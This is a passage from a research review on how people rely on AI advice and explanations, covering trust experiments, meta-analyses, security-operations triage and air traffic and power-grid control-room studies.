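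Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, recorded trust and reliance in the same experiment. Fifty-two online participants learned to diagnose an invented bone disease in cartoon creatures made of blocks. They judged 40 images alone, then again in a different order with advice, but no explanations, from an AI that was wrong on 12 of them. For one group the disease was mild and the bonus small, while for the other the disease was life-threatening and the bonus three times as large.

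Both groups had a median trust score of 3.38 out of 5, but the high-stakes group over-relied significantly more. Median RSR was 0.42 in the low-stakes group and 0.33 in the high-stakes group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Median RAIR was 0.61 and 0.67 respectively. The high-stakes group also took longer over each decision, and in that group extra time was associated with more deference to wrong advice. The result is evidence against the assumption that people will check advice properly when the consequences are serious, though trained operators may behave differently.

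Individual scores in such a study are rough. If the AI got 12 images wrong and a participant's first answer was right on six of them, that participant's RSR is based on six decisions, so one different choice would move it by about 17 percentage points.

Trust is also easy to manipulate. In an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani, people trusted a biased model almost ten times more with misleading explanations than with truthful ones that revealed the bias (cited in Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*).

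### Tests of predicting the AI's output

Some researchers test an explanation by asking people to predict what the AI will answer, on the assumption that people who can do this understand the AI. Buçinca and colleagues call this a proxy task because it stands in for the decision the person would really face. Their experiments show that the results of such tasks can be misleading.

Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on the plate. A simulated AI gave an answer, which was wrong in a quarter of cases, along with one of two explanations. One explanation showed four plates that the AI had classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

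In the prediction test, 183 people knew how much fat was on the plate and guessed the AI's answer. They were right 64 per cent of the time with either explanation, and most preferred the AI that showed similar plates. In the second experiment, another 102 people judged the fat content themselves, 65 of them with the AI's advice and explanations. Buçinca and colleagues found that most people now preferred the list of ingredients and trusted it more (3.68 against 3.44 out of 5). But when the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer in 63 per cent of cases with the similar plates and 48 per cent with the ingredients.

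So the prediction test did not detect a 15-point gap, and asking people which AI they preferred would have led a designer to pick the worse one. The team repeated both experiments and got the same main results. The participants were online workers and the "AI" was a script written for the study, but these weaknesses matter little here because the finding is about the tests rather than the technology.

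The likely reason is that people have to read an explanation to predict an AI's answer from it, whereas people making a decision can glance at the advice and move on. Experiments that ask people to decide once before seeing the advice and again afterwards have a weaker version of the same problem, because they make people think about the case first. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study by Green and Chen in which people performed best when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. An operator whose screen opens with a recommended plan doesn't have to do this, so such experiments may underestimate over-reliance at work.

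### Pooled results

A single experiment's result may reflect an unusual task or chance differences in its sample, so it helps to combine many experiments in a meta-analysis. Because studies score performance in different ways, the analyst puts their results on a common scale by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the typical spread of individual scores. Most of these analyses use a version called Hedges' g, which corrects for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

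*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to either result.

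The effect of combining people with AI depended on which was better at the task. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54), and when the person was better, it did better than either alone (g = 0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was 73 per cent accurate at two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55 per cent accurate alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was below the AI's score. In identifying birds, they were 81 per cent accurate alone and 90 per cent with the AI. The suggested explanation is that people who know a task well also know when to doubt the advice. If so, an experienced operator may gain more from an AI than these averages imply, at least until the AI becomes better at the task.

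A more direct test is to compare groups given AI advice with explanations to groups given it without, because experiments with explanations may differ in other ways from those without them. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) made this comparison for classification tasks, using 33 studies from 27 articles, with 7,706 participants in total. Explanations improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16), which would be less than one percentage point if participants' scores had a standard deviation of ten points.

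Even this estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poor randomisation or selective reporting. The effect was 0.28 in the high-risk studies and only 0.05 in the low-risk ones, where it was not statistically significant. By type of explanation, the effect was 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for similar past cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could also be due to chance. By contrast, AI advice with explanations improved accuracy by 0.52 over no help, so nearly all of the benefit seems to come from the advice.

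Results for generative AI look more favourable. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Much as in 2024, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). Unlike in 2024, the gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

That last result is tentative because it comes from comparing different experiments, and the team tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests. AI agents also found and read the papers and extracted the figures, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. A language model's explanation may also often contain facts or arguments that help with the task directly, which a chart of input weights does not. The result is a good reason to run controlled experiments with written explanations,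 but it doesn't outweigh Haag's finding.

These meta-analyses pool results on performance, but none pools RAIR or RSR. An average effect close to zero could mean that explanations do nothing, or that they help people accept good advice about as much as they make it harder to reject bad advice. Only individual studies address the second possibility, and their results conflict. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) found many studies in which explanations made reliance less appropriate and some in which they helped. Raees and Papangelis (2026) classed feature-based and example-based explanations as having no effect overall.

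The evidence suggests that explanations, as researchers have usually tested them, add little to accuracy and have not reliably helped people catch wrong advice. The people tested were mostly members of the public, since 20 of the 22 studies in that review used lay participants or crowd workers.

### Why rare errors are hard to study

The tools that infrastructure companies would accept are right nearly all the time, and they are dangerous on the rare occasions when they are wrong. Laboratory studies are badly suited to studying how people handle such rare errors, because most include too few cases. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that a typical study lasted one session and had a median of 30 cases. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable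 AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people made only eight loan decisions each.

If an AI is wrong once in 200 cases, the chance that a participant sees no error is 86 per cent over 30 cases (0.995³⁰) and 96 per cent over eight. Most participants would therefore contribute nothing to the measurement of RSR, which uses only cases where the AI is wrong and the participant's first answer was right.

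Researchers get round this by making the AI wrong far more often, in 25 per cent of cases in Buçinca and colleagues' study and 30 per cent in Johnson's. This produces enough errors to count, but it also gives participants good reason to keep checking, because they meet bad advice every few minutes. An operator who has seen 199 sound recommendations in a row has sensibly learned that checking is usually a waste of time. People may therefore achieve a higher RSR in the laboratory than they would at work.

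A study that kept AI errors rare would have to be very large. Participants are likely to treat the AI differently once they have noticed it make a mistake, so only the first error shows how they respond to an unexpected failure. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need two groups of roughly 100 people to detect an increase from 40 to 60 per cent in the share who reject the first wrong recommendation. If each person worked through 200 cases before that error, the study would involve 40,000 decisions. An operator who received one recommendation per shift would take about a year to reach the same point.

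Short studies also give people little chance to learn when the AI tends to fail. Only 10 of the 74 papers that Berger and colleagues examined included conditions where participants learned the right answer after each case. When people had explanations but no such feedback, they did worse with the AI than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.31). When they had both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but it is based on 24 effect sizes and its interval includes zero. None of the experiments varied feedback deliberately, so something else about those studies may explain the difference.

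If feedback is the cause, laboratory averages may understate what explanations can do for a professional who uses the same tool for years. But many operators would get little feedback, because an evening without faults doesn't show whether the switching plan they chose would have held if a line had failed. A company could supply some of that feedback in simulator training, by mixing occasional wrong recommendations in with many good ones and telling operators afterwards which were wrong. Over several years, the training records would also show how its staff respond to rare errors.

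## Why explanations often go unread in security operations centres

A security operations centre (SOC) is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for signs of attack. Monitoring software raises alerts, and an analyst triages each one by working out what happened and whether anyone needs to respond. *HESP* (2026), a paper on triage software, describes a typical case in which a company's web servers report a jump in failed logins and page errors. An attacker may be trying stolen passwords, but the company may also have ordered a security scan, or someone may have left an administration page open to the internet. Looking up the source address in a database of known attackers is slow, and the result would be the same for several of these causes. Checking the administration page's configuration is quick and shows whether the page is open to the internet, but the analyst has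 to think of doing it.

Analysts have little time to read explanations. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) reports that they usually have one to five minutes per alert, and that a language model often takes longer than that to write out its full reasoning. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 3,832 alerts a day per centre, of which staff ignore 62 per cent. Many of the rest are false alarms that people have to check by hand, as practitioners told Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic for *99% False Positives*.

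In a security operations centre (SOC), an AI model may give analysts a score or a label such as "malicious", and they can often click for an explanation. The software can log every click, so a SOC is a good place to find out whether professionals read explanations at all.

### What the logs of a live deployment showed

Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, used such logs to study a pilot deployment with 11 analysts who took turns handling incidents for a large company. They reported it in *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* at a 2022 workshop of NDSS, a security conference. A classifier labelled PDF files and macros (small programs inside documents) as malicious, benign or uncertain. The new tool used a version of SHAP to list the ten features that most influenced the label, with red bars pointing towards malicious and green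 bars towards benign. Analysts already had an older, less well organised display of explanations.

The team recorded clicks and mouse movements for 36 days before the new tool arrived and 43 days afterwards. The classifier triggered 2,834 alerts in that time, and analysts promoted 17 of them to "events" for deeper investigation. They opened the old explanation in two of nine events and the new one in two of eight.

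These numbers are too small to compare the two displays, since one more opening would have raised the second rate from 25 to 38 per cent. But analysts handled most events without looking at an explanation, even though these were the alerts they took most seriously. The analysis leaves out the other 2,817 alerts, where analysts probably had even less reason to look.

Nyre-Yu and colleagues also say that the tool did not improve the accuracy of analysts' decisions. However, they recorded only whether the analyst agreed with the classifier, not which of them was right, so their results support a weaker claim. Analysts agreed with the classifier in 15 of the 16 events where it gave a definite label, and the remaining event was still under investigation. They had also agreed in all nine events before the tool was introduced, which left little room for agreement to increase.

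The researchers suggest that explanations went unread partly because of where they appeared. The classifier's label was in the incident system where analysts recorded their conclusions, but the explanation was in a fold-out menu in a separate program. The team ran a day of training to help people find it, but some analysts missed the training and later gave that as their reason for not using the explanation tool.

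A better position might not have been enough, because the explanation covered why the classifier had reacted, and analysts needed to decide whether a file was dangerous. The classifier's label was only one piece of evidence, and other detectors often contradicted it. Analysts could also inspect the file itself or use displays that developers had built from analysts' feedback. Working out why one detector had reacted was a detour, and checking detectors was not part of their job. They also seemed to trust the classifier already. Nyre-Yu and colleagues had assumed that understanding the model would help with triage, which they now call a false premise. Only one of the 11 analysts answered their survey on trust and satisfaction, so these reasons are largely the researchers' own interpretation.

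The people who maintain the model had more use for explanations, because part of their job is to find files it has misclassified and add them to its training data. The team interviewed three of them, and all three said the display lacked the most important information, the model's confidence in its label.

### What analysts say they want

Interview findings are more favourable. In *Towards XAI in the SOC*, Eriksson and Grov showed two alerts to ten people who worked in or supported a SOC. Both alerts were about a network scan, in which an attacker probes a machine to see what it runs. A hand-written rule produced one alert, which named the type of scan. A neural network produced the other, which participants saw without an explanation, with a LIME explanation and with a SHAP explanation. The top line of the SHAP table was a protocol field with the value "ipv6-no" and an importance of 0.18.

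Participants saw some use in the two explanation methods. One said that they showed values "I never would have thought of checking" and that starting with the most important ones sped up the work. But the group as a whole did not think the explanations saved time compared with the hand-written rule, or gave them enough information to make a decision. Many also wanted to know more about how the model worked in general, which surprised Eriksson and Grov, who had planned to hide such details from analysts.

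Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24. They report that participants were willing to accept output even from a less accurate AI model, as long as the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. This should worry a SOC manager, although the study did not test how participants would respond to wrong advice.

The same interviews suggest why the logs look so different. One analyst said, "During triage, I ignore lengthy explanations." Participants wanted a short reason, such as a link to a known malicious domain, and a recommended next step. They also wanted facts about their own organisation, such as what a machine is for and who uses it. They rarely mentioned using charts of feature contributions in real time.

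### Why stated demand and observed use can differ

Part of the gap between wanting explanations and opening them comes from how researchers ask. Interviewees are shown an explanation and can read it without extra effort, while analysts on shift have to leave the incident system and find the right menu as the queue grows. Analysts may want explanations to be available but open them only when something looks odd, which would be consistent with two openings in eight events.

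The word "explanation" also covers two things. When analysts ask why an alert fired, they mostly want to know what happened on the network, such as whose machine it was and whether it normally contacts that address. SHAP describes which inputs moved the model's score, so analysts who ask for explanations in a survey may still ignore SHAP at work. *REFINE* (2026) cites a study by Singh and colleagues that fits this reading, as analysts in it used language models mainly to understand alerts rather than to make the triage decision.

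The samples probably differ too. Rastogi and colleagues advertised their survey on professional forums and asked people to pass it on. People who care about AI explanations are more likely to spend 15 to 20 minutes answering questions about them. In the pilot, only one of the 11 analysts replied to a 16-item questionnaire.

The logs contain only 17 events, but they are still better evidence than the interviews of whether analysts read explanations. The interviews are more useful for working out what a better explanation would include.

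### Right decisions with wrong reasons

People often demand that AI systems explain their decisions because they assume that the experts who use them can explain their own. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested that assumption on 12 full-time analysts at a SOC in German-speaking Europe. The SOC monitors industrial controllers as well as ordinary computers. For each of six cases from the SOC's own records, the analysts decided whether the alarm was real or false and wrote down why. They had 30 minutes in total and could use their usual tools, but no AI.

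Participants made the correct decision in 60 of 72 cases, or 83 per cent. They gave reasons for 57 of those correct decisions, but the reviewers accepted only 22 of the reasons, or 39 per cent, as reflecting the real cause. (The paper's case-by-case results add up to 23.) Neither experience nor confidence predicted who would explain well. One participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasons.

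The analysts' score of 83 per cent is less certain than it looks. The paper labels four of the six alarms as false, so someone who answered "false alarm" every time would have scored 67 per cent. One of those four was a routine Windows connection check, but according to a footnote it was a true alarm because the machine involved should never have sent such traffic. If the footnote is right, the score falls to 75 per cent.

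The 39 per cent figure depends on a strict standard. Reviewers rejected statements such as "the security software recognised it as malicious", which is true but would fit almost any alert. Moosmann and colleagues accept that some analysts may have known the reason and phrased it badly. The analysts also had only about five minutes per case and could not consult each other, which they might do on a normal shift.

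Anyone who would keep an AI system out of a security operations centre because it can't give good reasons is setting a standard that human analysts often couldn't meet. Organisations trust analysts largely on their record, and they could judge a classifier the same way, by testing it on alerts whose causes they know.

There are still reasons to hold software to a higher standard than analysts. A model that has learned a bad rule applies it to every alert in every organisation that uses the model, whereas a dozen analysts make different mistakes and can answer follow-up questions. A SHAP chart would also usually fail the test the analysts took, because it doesn't name the cause of an alarm. A fair policy would not reject software just because it gives no explanation, but would require written reasons where someone will use them, such as when one shift hands a case to the next.

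The result also casts doubt on how well analysts can check an AI's reasons. An analyst who reaches the right answer by intuition has no explicit reasons to compare with the AI's, and may not notice when a plausible explanation is wrong.

### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a general account of why people so often skip explanations. Someone who receives AI advice can accept it, check it or do the task alone, and people tend to choose whichever option seems to offer the most benefit for the effort. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance when it makes checking the advice much easier than doing the task. In many earlier experiments, the explanations didn't make checking much easier. For example, reading an AI's argument about a passage of text takes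 about as much effort as reading the passage.

A simplified version of the account fits in one line. Checking pays when

c < p × L

where c is the time a check takes, p is the chance that the AI is wrong, and L is the time lost by acting on wrong advice. This assumes that the check always finds the error. In an invented example, a mistake costs an analyst 100 minutes and the AI is wrong once in 50 alerts, so a check is worth two minutes. If it takes four minutes, an analyst who skips it saves time on average. If a better display cuts it to 30 seconds, checking pays.

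If a missed error takes up 100 minutes of an analyst's time, and the AI improves until it is wrong only once in 500 alerts, checking each alert is worth an average of only 12 seconds of the analyst's time. The company may want longer checks, since a missed attack could do it far more harm than the loss of 100 minutes of one person's time, but the analyst feels the pressure of the queue more directly than the small chance of a disaster.

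Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people followed wrong advice about as often with an explanation as without one. In harder mazes, which took a lot of work to solve alone, explanations reduced over-reliance, and they reduced it more when they were easier to follow. Over-reliance also fell when a right answer earned more money.

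That last result seems to conflict with Johnson's diagnosis experiment, in which higher stakes and a larger bonus increased over-reliance. The results probably differ because anyone can check a route through a maze by tracing it, whereas Johnson's participants had no explanation and no sure way to check a diagnosis. Higher stakes may help only when people have a workable way to check the answer.

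### How long people look

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, measured how long people spent on an AI's advice. They recruited 283 people online to predict which university students would drop out. For each of 15 students, participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and made a final choice. In 44.8 per cent of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the step where they saw the suggestion. That figure seems to include the quarter of participants who saw advice without an explanation, so it may overstate how often people spent so little time on explanations.

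The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation telling people to pick the wrong answer, and 87 per cent of those who saw that explanation did not follow it. This was a harsh test because the instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with what every participant had already chosen.

When the AI agreed with people in the study, they took only 54 per cent as long to make their final choice as when it disagreed. This is a sensible way to save time, but if a person and the AI make the same mistake, the person is least likely to read the explanation that might have exposed it. Analysts in the Sandia pilot agreed with the classifier on nearly every event, which may be another reason they opened so few explanations.

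Getting people to look at explanations for longer would not necessarily help. Participants spent four times as long on the second step with written explanations as with advice alone, and were much more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it differed from their own. But participants with no experience of AI who read written explanations switched in 73.3 per cent of cases when the AI was wrong and 76.7 per cent when it was right. The explanations had made them more willing to follow the AI but hardly any better at telling good advice from bad.

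Both the maze experiments and the student study used lay participants, who had little to lose. A security analyst knows the work better and may have to answer for a missed attack, but also has thousands of alerts waiting, so the studies' times and percentages should not be applied to a SOC. The cost-benefit account is more likely to apply, because it explains what happened in the pilot. A chart of ten features did not show whether a file was malicious, so an analyst still had to inspect the file, and reading the chart only added to the time this took.

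In one case that Moosmann and colleagues used, the suspicious traffic came from the company's own security scanner, which analysts could find with a single lookup in the company's equipment list. All 12 analysts made the right call and eight gave the right reason. In another case, the traffic was normal for the company's developers, but the alert did not include that information. Eleven analysts made the right call, but only one could explain why. Participants later complained of missing information, although nearly all of it was in their logs or the equipment list. These results suggest that an AI tool would give analysts a reason they could confirm in seconds if it fetched the relevant entry and showed it beside the verdict, on the screen where they already work.

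## Explanations in air traffic, power and water control rooms

Researchers mostly rely on simulators to study how control-room operators use AI advice, because a bad decision can endanger lives. Operators also make fewer decisions than security analysts, who handle so many alerts that software logs can show which explanations they open. Much of the research on operators comes from air traffic control, where the EU's SESAR research programme has funded three projects on explanations.

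An en-route controller looks after aircraft at cruising altitude. Two aircraft are in conflict if their paths would bring them too close. One of the projects defined this as less than 5 nautical miles apart horizontally and less than 1,000 feet apart vertically. The controller keeps them apart by telling one or both pilots to turn, climb, descend or change speed. Several instructions will usually work, and controllers differ in which they prefer. An AI tool can suggest one, such as turning the northern aircraft 15 degrees to the right, and an explanation can show what the turn is meant to achieve.

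### Advice that matches the controller's style

Controllers might accept advice more readily if it resembles what they would have done. Hilburn and colleagues showed 16 controllers disguised versions of their own past solutions. The controllers accepted these more often, and responded to them faster, than solutions in a different style. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, describes that result and reports a larger experiment from the MAHALO project that also varied how much the software explained.

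They first asked 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden to solve 36 conflicts each without help, then prepared three types of advice:

- Personal advice followed patterns in that controller's own solutions.
- Group advice came from a neural network trained on many controllers' solutions.
- Optimised advice ignored what controllers had done and aimed to keep aircraft apart with small detours.

Several weeks later, the same controllers faced two of the conflicts again, with every combination of the three types of advice and three levels of explanation. At the lowest level, the screen showed only a line for the new heading. The middle level added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds. The highest level also included text giving the distance the turn would leave between the aircraft. Controllers could accept or edit the advice, and those in Sweden could also reject it.

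The team discarded faulty data from two people, which left 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. It analysed the countries separately because the advice and the software differed. It therefore ran four tests on each measure, one for each conflict in each country.

| Measure | Effect of the type of advice | Overall effect of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the advice | Significant in three of four tests (p = 0.003 or less) | None |
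| Change to the planned distance between aircraft | Significant in three of four (p = 0.046 or less) | None |
| Workload | Significant in one of four (p = 0.044) | None |
| Response time | Significant in one of four (p = 0.005) | None |

In Sweden, controllers mostly accepted advice modelled on themselves (personal advice) unchanged, but often edited the optimised advice. For one traffic conflict in Italy, however, controllers agreed more with the optimised advice than with the personal advice. They also changed its planned distance less, by an average of 0.54 nautical miles compared with 1.62 for personal advice.

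Westin and colleagues suggest that the personal advice did not closely match the controllers' own solutions. They had only six solutions per person for each conflict, which was too few to train a reliable model, and most controllers varied in which aircraft they turned and in which direction. The optimised advice also differed between the two countries. In Italy, it arrived early and was meant to keep aircraft about 7 miles apart, while in Sweden it arrived late and was meant to keep them more than 10 miles apart.

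The only significant result involving explanation was an interaction with the type of advice in the other Italian conflict (p = 0.011). As the level of explanation rose, controllers agreed more with group advice and less with personal and optimised advice.

The results on acceptance and understanding are harder to interpret because the team's statistical test compared the ratings for all nine combinations of advice and explanation at once. It found differences in acceptance in three of the four cases and in understanding in two, but it can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. The ratings give little sign that explanations helped. For the group advice that Swedish controllers found hardest to understand, the middle half of ratings ran from 3 to 6 out of 6 with the least explanation and from 3 to 5.3 with the most.

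With so few people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. A simple comparison of two displays among 18 people can reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. The average effect of explanations on accuracy in Haag's meta-analysis was 0.09.

### When explanations reveal a disagreement

The researchers had expected explanations to make controllers more positive about the advice, but the data showed a slight trend in the opposite direction. They think this is because the fuller explanations made the planned distance between the aircraft easier to see. A controller who likes to leave 6 miles and reads that the advice would leave 10 can tell at once that it doesn't match their preference.

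To explore this, the researchers divided the controllers in each country into those whose usual distance was close to the optimised target and those whose was further from it. In one Italian conflict with the fullest explanation, the median controller in the closer group did not change the planned distance, while the median controller in the further group changed it by 2.57 miles. With less explanation, the difference was in the same direction but not significant.

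Other measures showed a similar pattern, though the evidence is weak. Seven measures, three levels of explanation and four conflicts make 84 possible comparisons, of which about four would look significant by chance. Eleven looked significant, but one of them went in the opposite direction, with the further group agreeing more.

Westin and colleagues conclude that designers should aim for understanding rather than acceptance, because someone who understands advice may have good reason to reject it. That aim is sensible, but the experiment can't show whether the explanations achieved it, because the optimised advice had target distances of 6.6 to 10.7 miles, all safely above 5. Controllers could therefore accept the advice without making a mistake, and any edits they made reflected a preference.

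### Plain advice against richer displays

The ARTIMATION project compared plain advice with two more elaborate displays. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, by Hurter, Degas and colleagues, reports an experiment with 21 people at ENAC, the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. The detailed description of the sample lists 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students about to start work. The abstract reverses these numbers, but the detailed description is probably right, since the interview results also refer to 11 experts.

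The advice came from a genetic algorithm, a form of evolutionary search, which favoured solutions with few conflicts, short routes and few instructions. Participants saw its best solution in one of three forms:

- The plain display, which the researchers call the "black box", showed the new routes and the instructions in order.
- The heat map added green areas where each aircraft could safely fly and red areas where it would cause a conflict, based on the candidates that the algorithm had tried.
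- The storyboard showed the solution step by step, with a less efficient alternative and a last safe option for a controller who delayed.

For each conflict, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied the display for 30 to 60 seconds and drew the solution they would use. They rated their understanding after each conflict, and rated the tool as a whole after each type of display.

| Statement (average agreement out of 5) | Plain | Heat map | Storyboard |
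|---|---|---|---|
| The tool is clear and understandable | 3.67 | 3.22 | 2.56 |
| I felt confident using it | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
| I would like to use it in future | 3.22 | 2.23 | 2.78 |
| I like the interface | 3.78 | 2.67 | 2.22 |

These averages seem to leave out some participants, because no set of 21 whole-number ratings averages 3.22, although a set of nine or 18 could. The statistical tests are consistent with the table. Participants found the plain display more acceptable than the heat map (p = 0.033) or the storyboard (p < 0.001), and they understood the solution better with the plain display than with the storyboard (p = 0.030). Trust did not differ significantly between displays.

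In interviews, all 11 experts preferred the plain display, mainly because they could decide faster with it. Students liked the look of the heat map, but six of the ten chose the plain display for future use. Several participants worried that the coloured areas would hide important information on the radar screen.

The experts may have preferred the plain display partly because it resembled tools they already used and they had little training with the others. But they also had practical objections to the advice itself. Experienced controllers sometimes spread small changes across several flights so that no single one takes a long detour, whereas the algorithm tended to move fewer aircraft. The heat map showed them what the algorithm had tried, but it didn't bring the advice into line with their priorities.

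When they disagreed with the software, experts tended to assume their own solution was better, and one feared he couldn't recover quickly if he accepted someone else's plan and it went wrong. Students treated the software's solution as equal to their own and more often said it made them doubt theirs. This difference could lead experts to reject good advice and students to accept bad advice, but the evidence is only remarks from interviews.

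### Two papers on one heat-map experiment

Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) appear to contradict this in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*. They report that people were more willing to use the heat map than the plain display (p = 0.048).

The study by Cartocci and colleagues should not be counted as a separate experiment from that of Hurter and colleagues. The participants match in number, age, sex and job, and both papers describe the same simulator and genetic algorithm. Cartocci and colleagues also used ARTIMATION data and refer readers to the earlier paper for details of the interviews.

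"Willingness to use" in the later paper combines the same statements, about future use and liking the interface, that Hurter and colleagues combined as "acceptability". Both papers use the same answers from the same people, so they can't both be right about which display those people favoured. The earlier result is more credible because it agrees with the published averages and with the experts' unanimous preference. In their summary of the interviews, Cartocci and colleagues also report that experts favoured the plain display. Their paper was published as an unedited manuscript, so the direction of the effect may be a mistake.

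The later paper adds a measure of mental workload from electrodes on the scalp. The researchers divided the strength of one brain rhythm at the front of the head by the strength of another towards the back. This ratio tends to rise as people work harder. It was lower with the heat map (p = 0.034), for both experts and students.

Cartocci and colleagues suggest that such displays could reduce errors and speed up decisions, but acknowledge that they have no data on speed, accuracy or errors. Without such data, a lower reading could mean that the heat map made the conflict easier to grasp, or that people thought about it less.

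### Whether people want the explanation when they have time

Hurter and colleagues recommend leaving explanations out of urgent tasks and using them in training or after the event. TAPAS, a Spanish-led project, allows a comparison between an urgent task and a slower one. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, by Valle, Lema and colleagues, describes three-day trials of two tools with staff of ENAIRE, which runs Spain's air traffic control.

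The slower task was flow management. Staff look for places where the next day's traffic would exceed what controllers can handle, then hold some flights on the ground. In the TAPAS tool, a neural network determined how much delay to add to each flight, in steps of up to ten minutes. A decision tree imitated the network and gave reasons for and against each delay.

The flow managers considered these explanations appropriate but said that the tool showed too much. They didn't want to know how the algorithm had reached its solution step by step, except perhaps during training or when certifying the software. They did want to see how the whole plan would affect each sector of airspace, for example how much delay it would save. Lack of time can't fully explain why they didn't want the steps, since they were planning a day ahead. They already trusted a program that allocates delays because it solves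 the problem, even though they didn't know how it works.

For conflicts between aircraft, where minutes matter, the team left out explanations of the model. The display listed the aircraft involved, the time left, how close they would come and a ranking of possible instructions. Controllers said this was enough. They preferred to see one solution by default, with others available on request. They also found the display much more useful after the team moved it from a second monitor onto the radar screen, where they could read it without looking away from the traffic.

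Controllers tended to accept instructions they disagreed with if those instructions solved the conflict. This is reasonable when the tool is reliable, but risky if an instruction solves the conflict on the screen and creates another a few minutes later. Valle and colleagues list this problem among the things that could damage trust.

### What controllers say they need explanations for

For *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight licensed air traffic control officers (ATCOs) from four countries before building anything. They asked the controllers to imagine a busy sector in which an AI system suggests turning one aircraft and changing the altitude of another. For each of 11 situations, the controllers said whether they would accept the advice and whether they would need an explanation.

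| Situation | Controllers who wanted an explanation |
|---|---|
| Writing a report afterwards | 8 of 8 |
| Justifying the decision to a supervisor | 7 of 8 |
| Learning from the AI | 6 of 8 |
| Asking why two similar conflicts got different advice | 6 of 8 |
| Disagreeing with the AI | 4 of 8 |
| Agreeing with the AI | 1 of 8, and only on demand |

The strongest demand was for explanations controllers could use after the event. Some hoped the AI would help them describe what had happened or cite the relevant regulation, and two thought it could write the account in a way that protected them. Yet the controllers ranked checking that the advice was safe as the most important of the 11 situations, and reports and talks with supervisors as the least important, because these don't affect live traffic. The differences in ranking weren't statistically significant (p = 0.098), as one might expect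 with eight people.

Five of the eight controllers saw no need for an explanation when they doubted a new system, and one pointed out that someone who distrusts the AI will distrust its explanation too. Explanations may therefore not win over sceptics. Valle and colleagues came to a similar view from their trials and expect trust to come from using a system that works.

Like Spillner and colleagues' participants, controllers who skip explanations when the AI agrees with them risk missing a mistake that they and the AI have both made, such as overlooking a third aircraft.

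These are only stated wishes, but in the trials too, controllers saw more use for explanations away from live traffic. The EU's aviation safety agency also includes "appropriate timing" in its definition of explainability. A company could therefore keep the live screen simple and store a fuller explanation for training and reports.

### Power-grid operators and GridOptions

TenneT's GridOptions has an advantage over these prototypes because operators have it in a real control room. It also gives them evidence for and against several plans instead of a single recommendation. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues tested it with all eight of its users, who were senior operators (*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, 2025). Two of the paper's five authors work for TenneT.

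In the first round, each of the eight operators worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Four made no mistakes, two asked a question about the substation drawings at the end, and two needed help more often, but nobody failed a task. The researchers then chose three operators for a second round of broader tasks, two of them because they had done so well in the first.

| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
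|---|---|---|
| Success at the tasks | 90 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |

The high usability score is encouraging, but it comes from only three people, two of whom were already among the tool's most skilled users. A workload of zero suggests that the tasks were easier than a difficult shift. The trust score is less specific to GridOptions than it sounds, because the questionnaire focused on general confidence in AI decision-support tools and on whether operators would accept them for daily use.

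The three operators first looked at the normal plan in the tool and found the hours with overloads, then opened a table to see which lines were affected. They compared the alternative plans, picked one and checked its line loadings in the same way. Sometimes they skipped the last step, the drawing of the exact switching actions, because they already knew what those actions would be.

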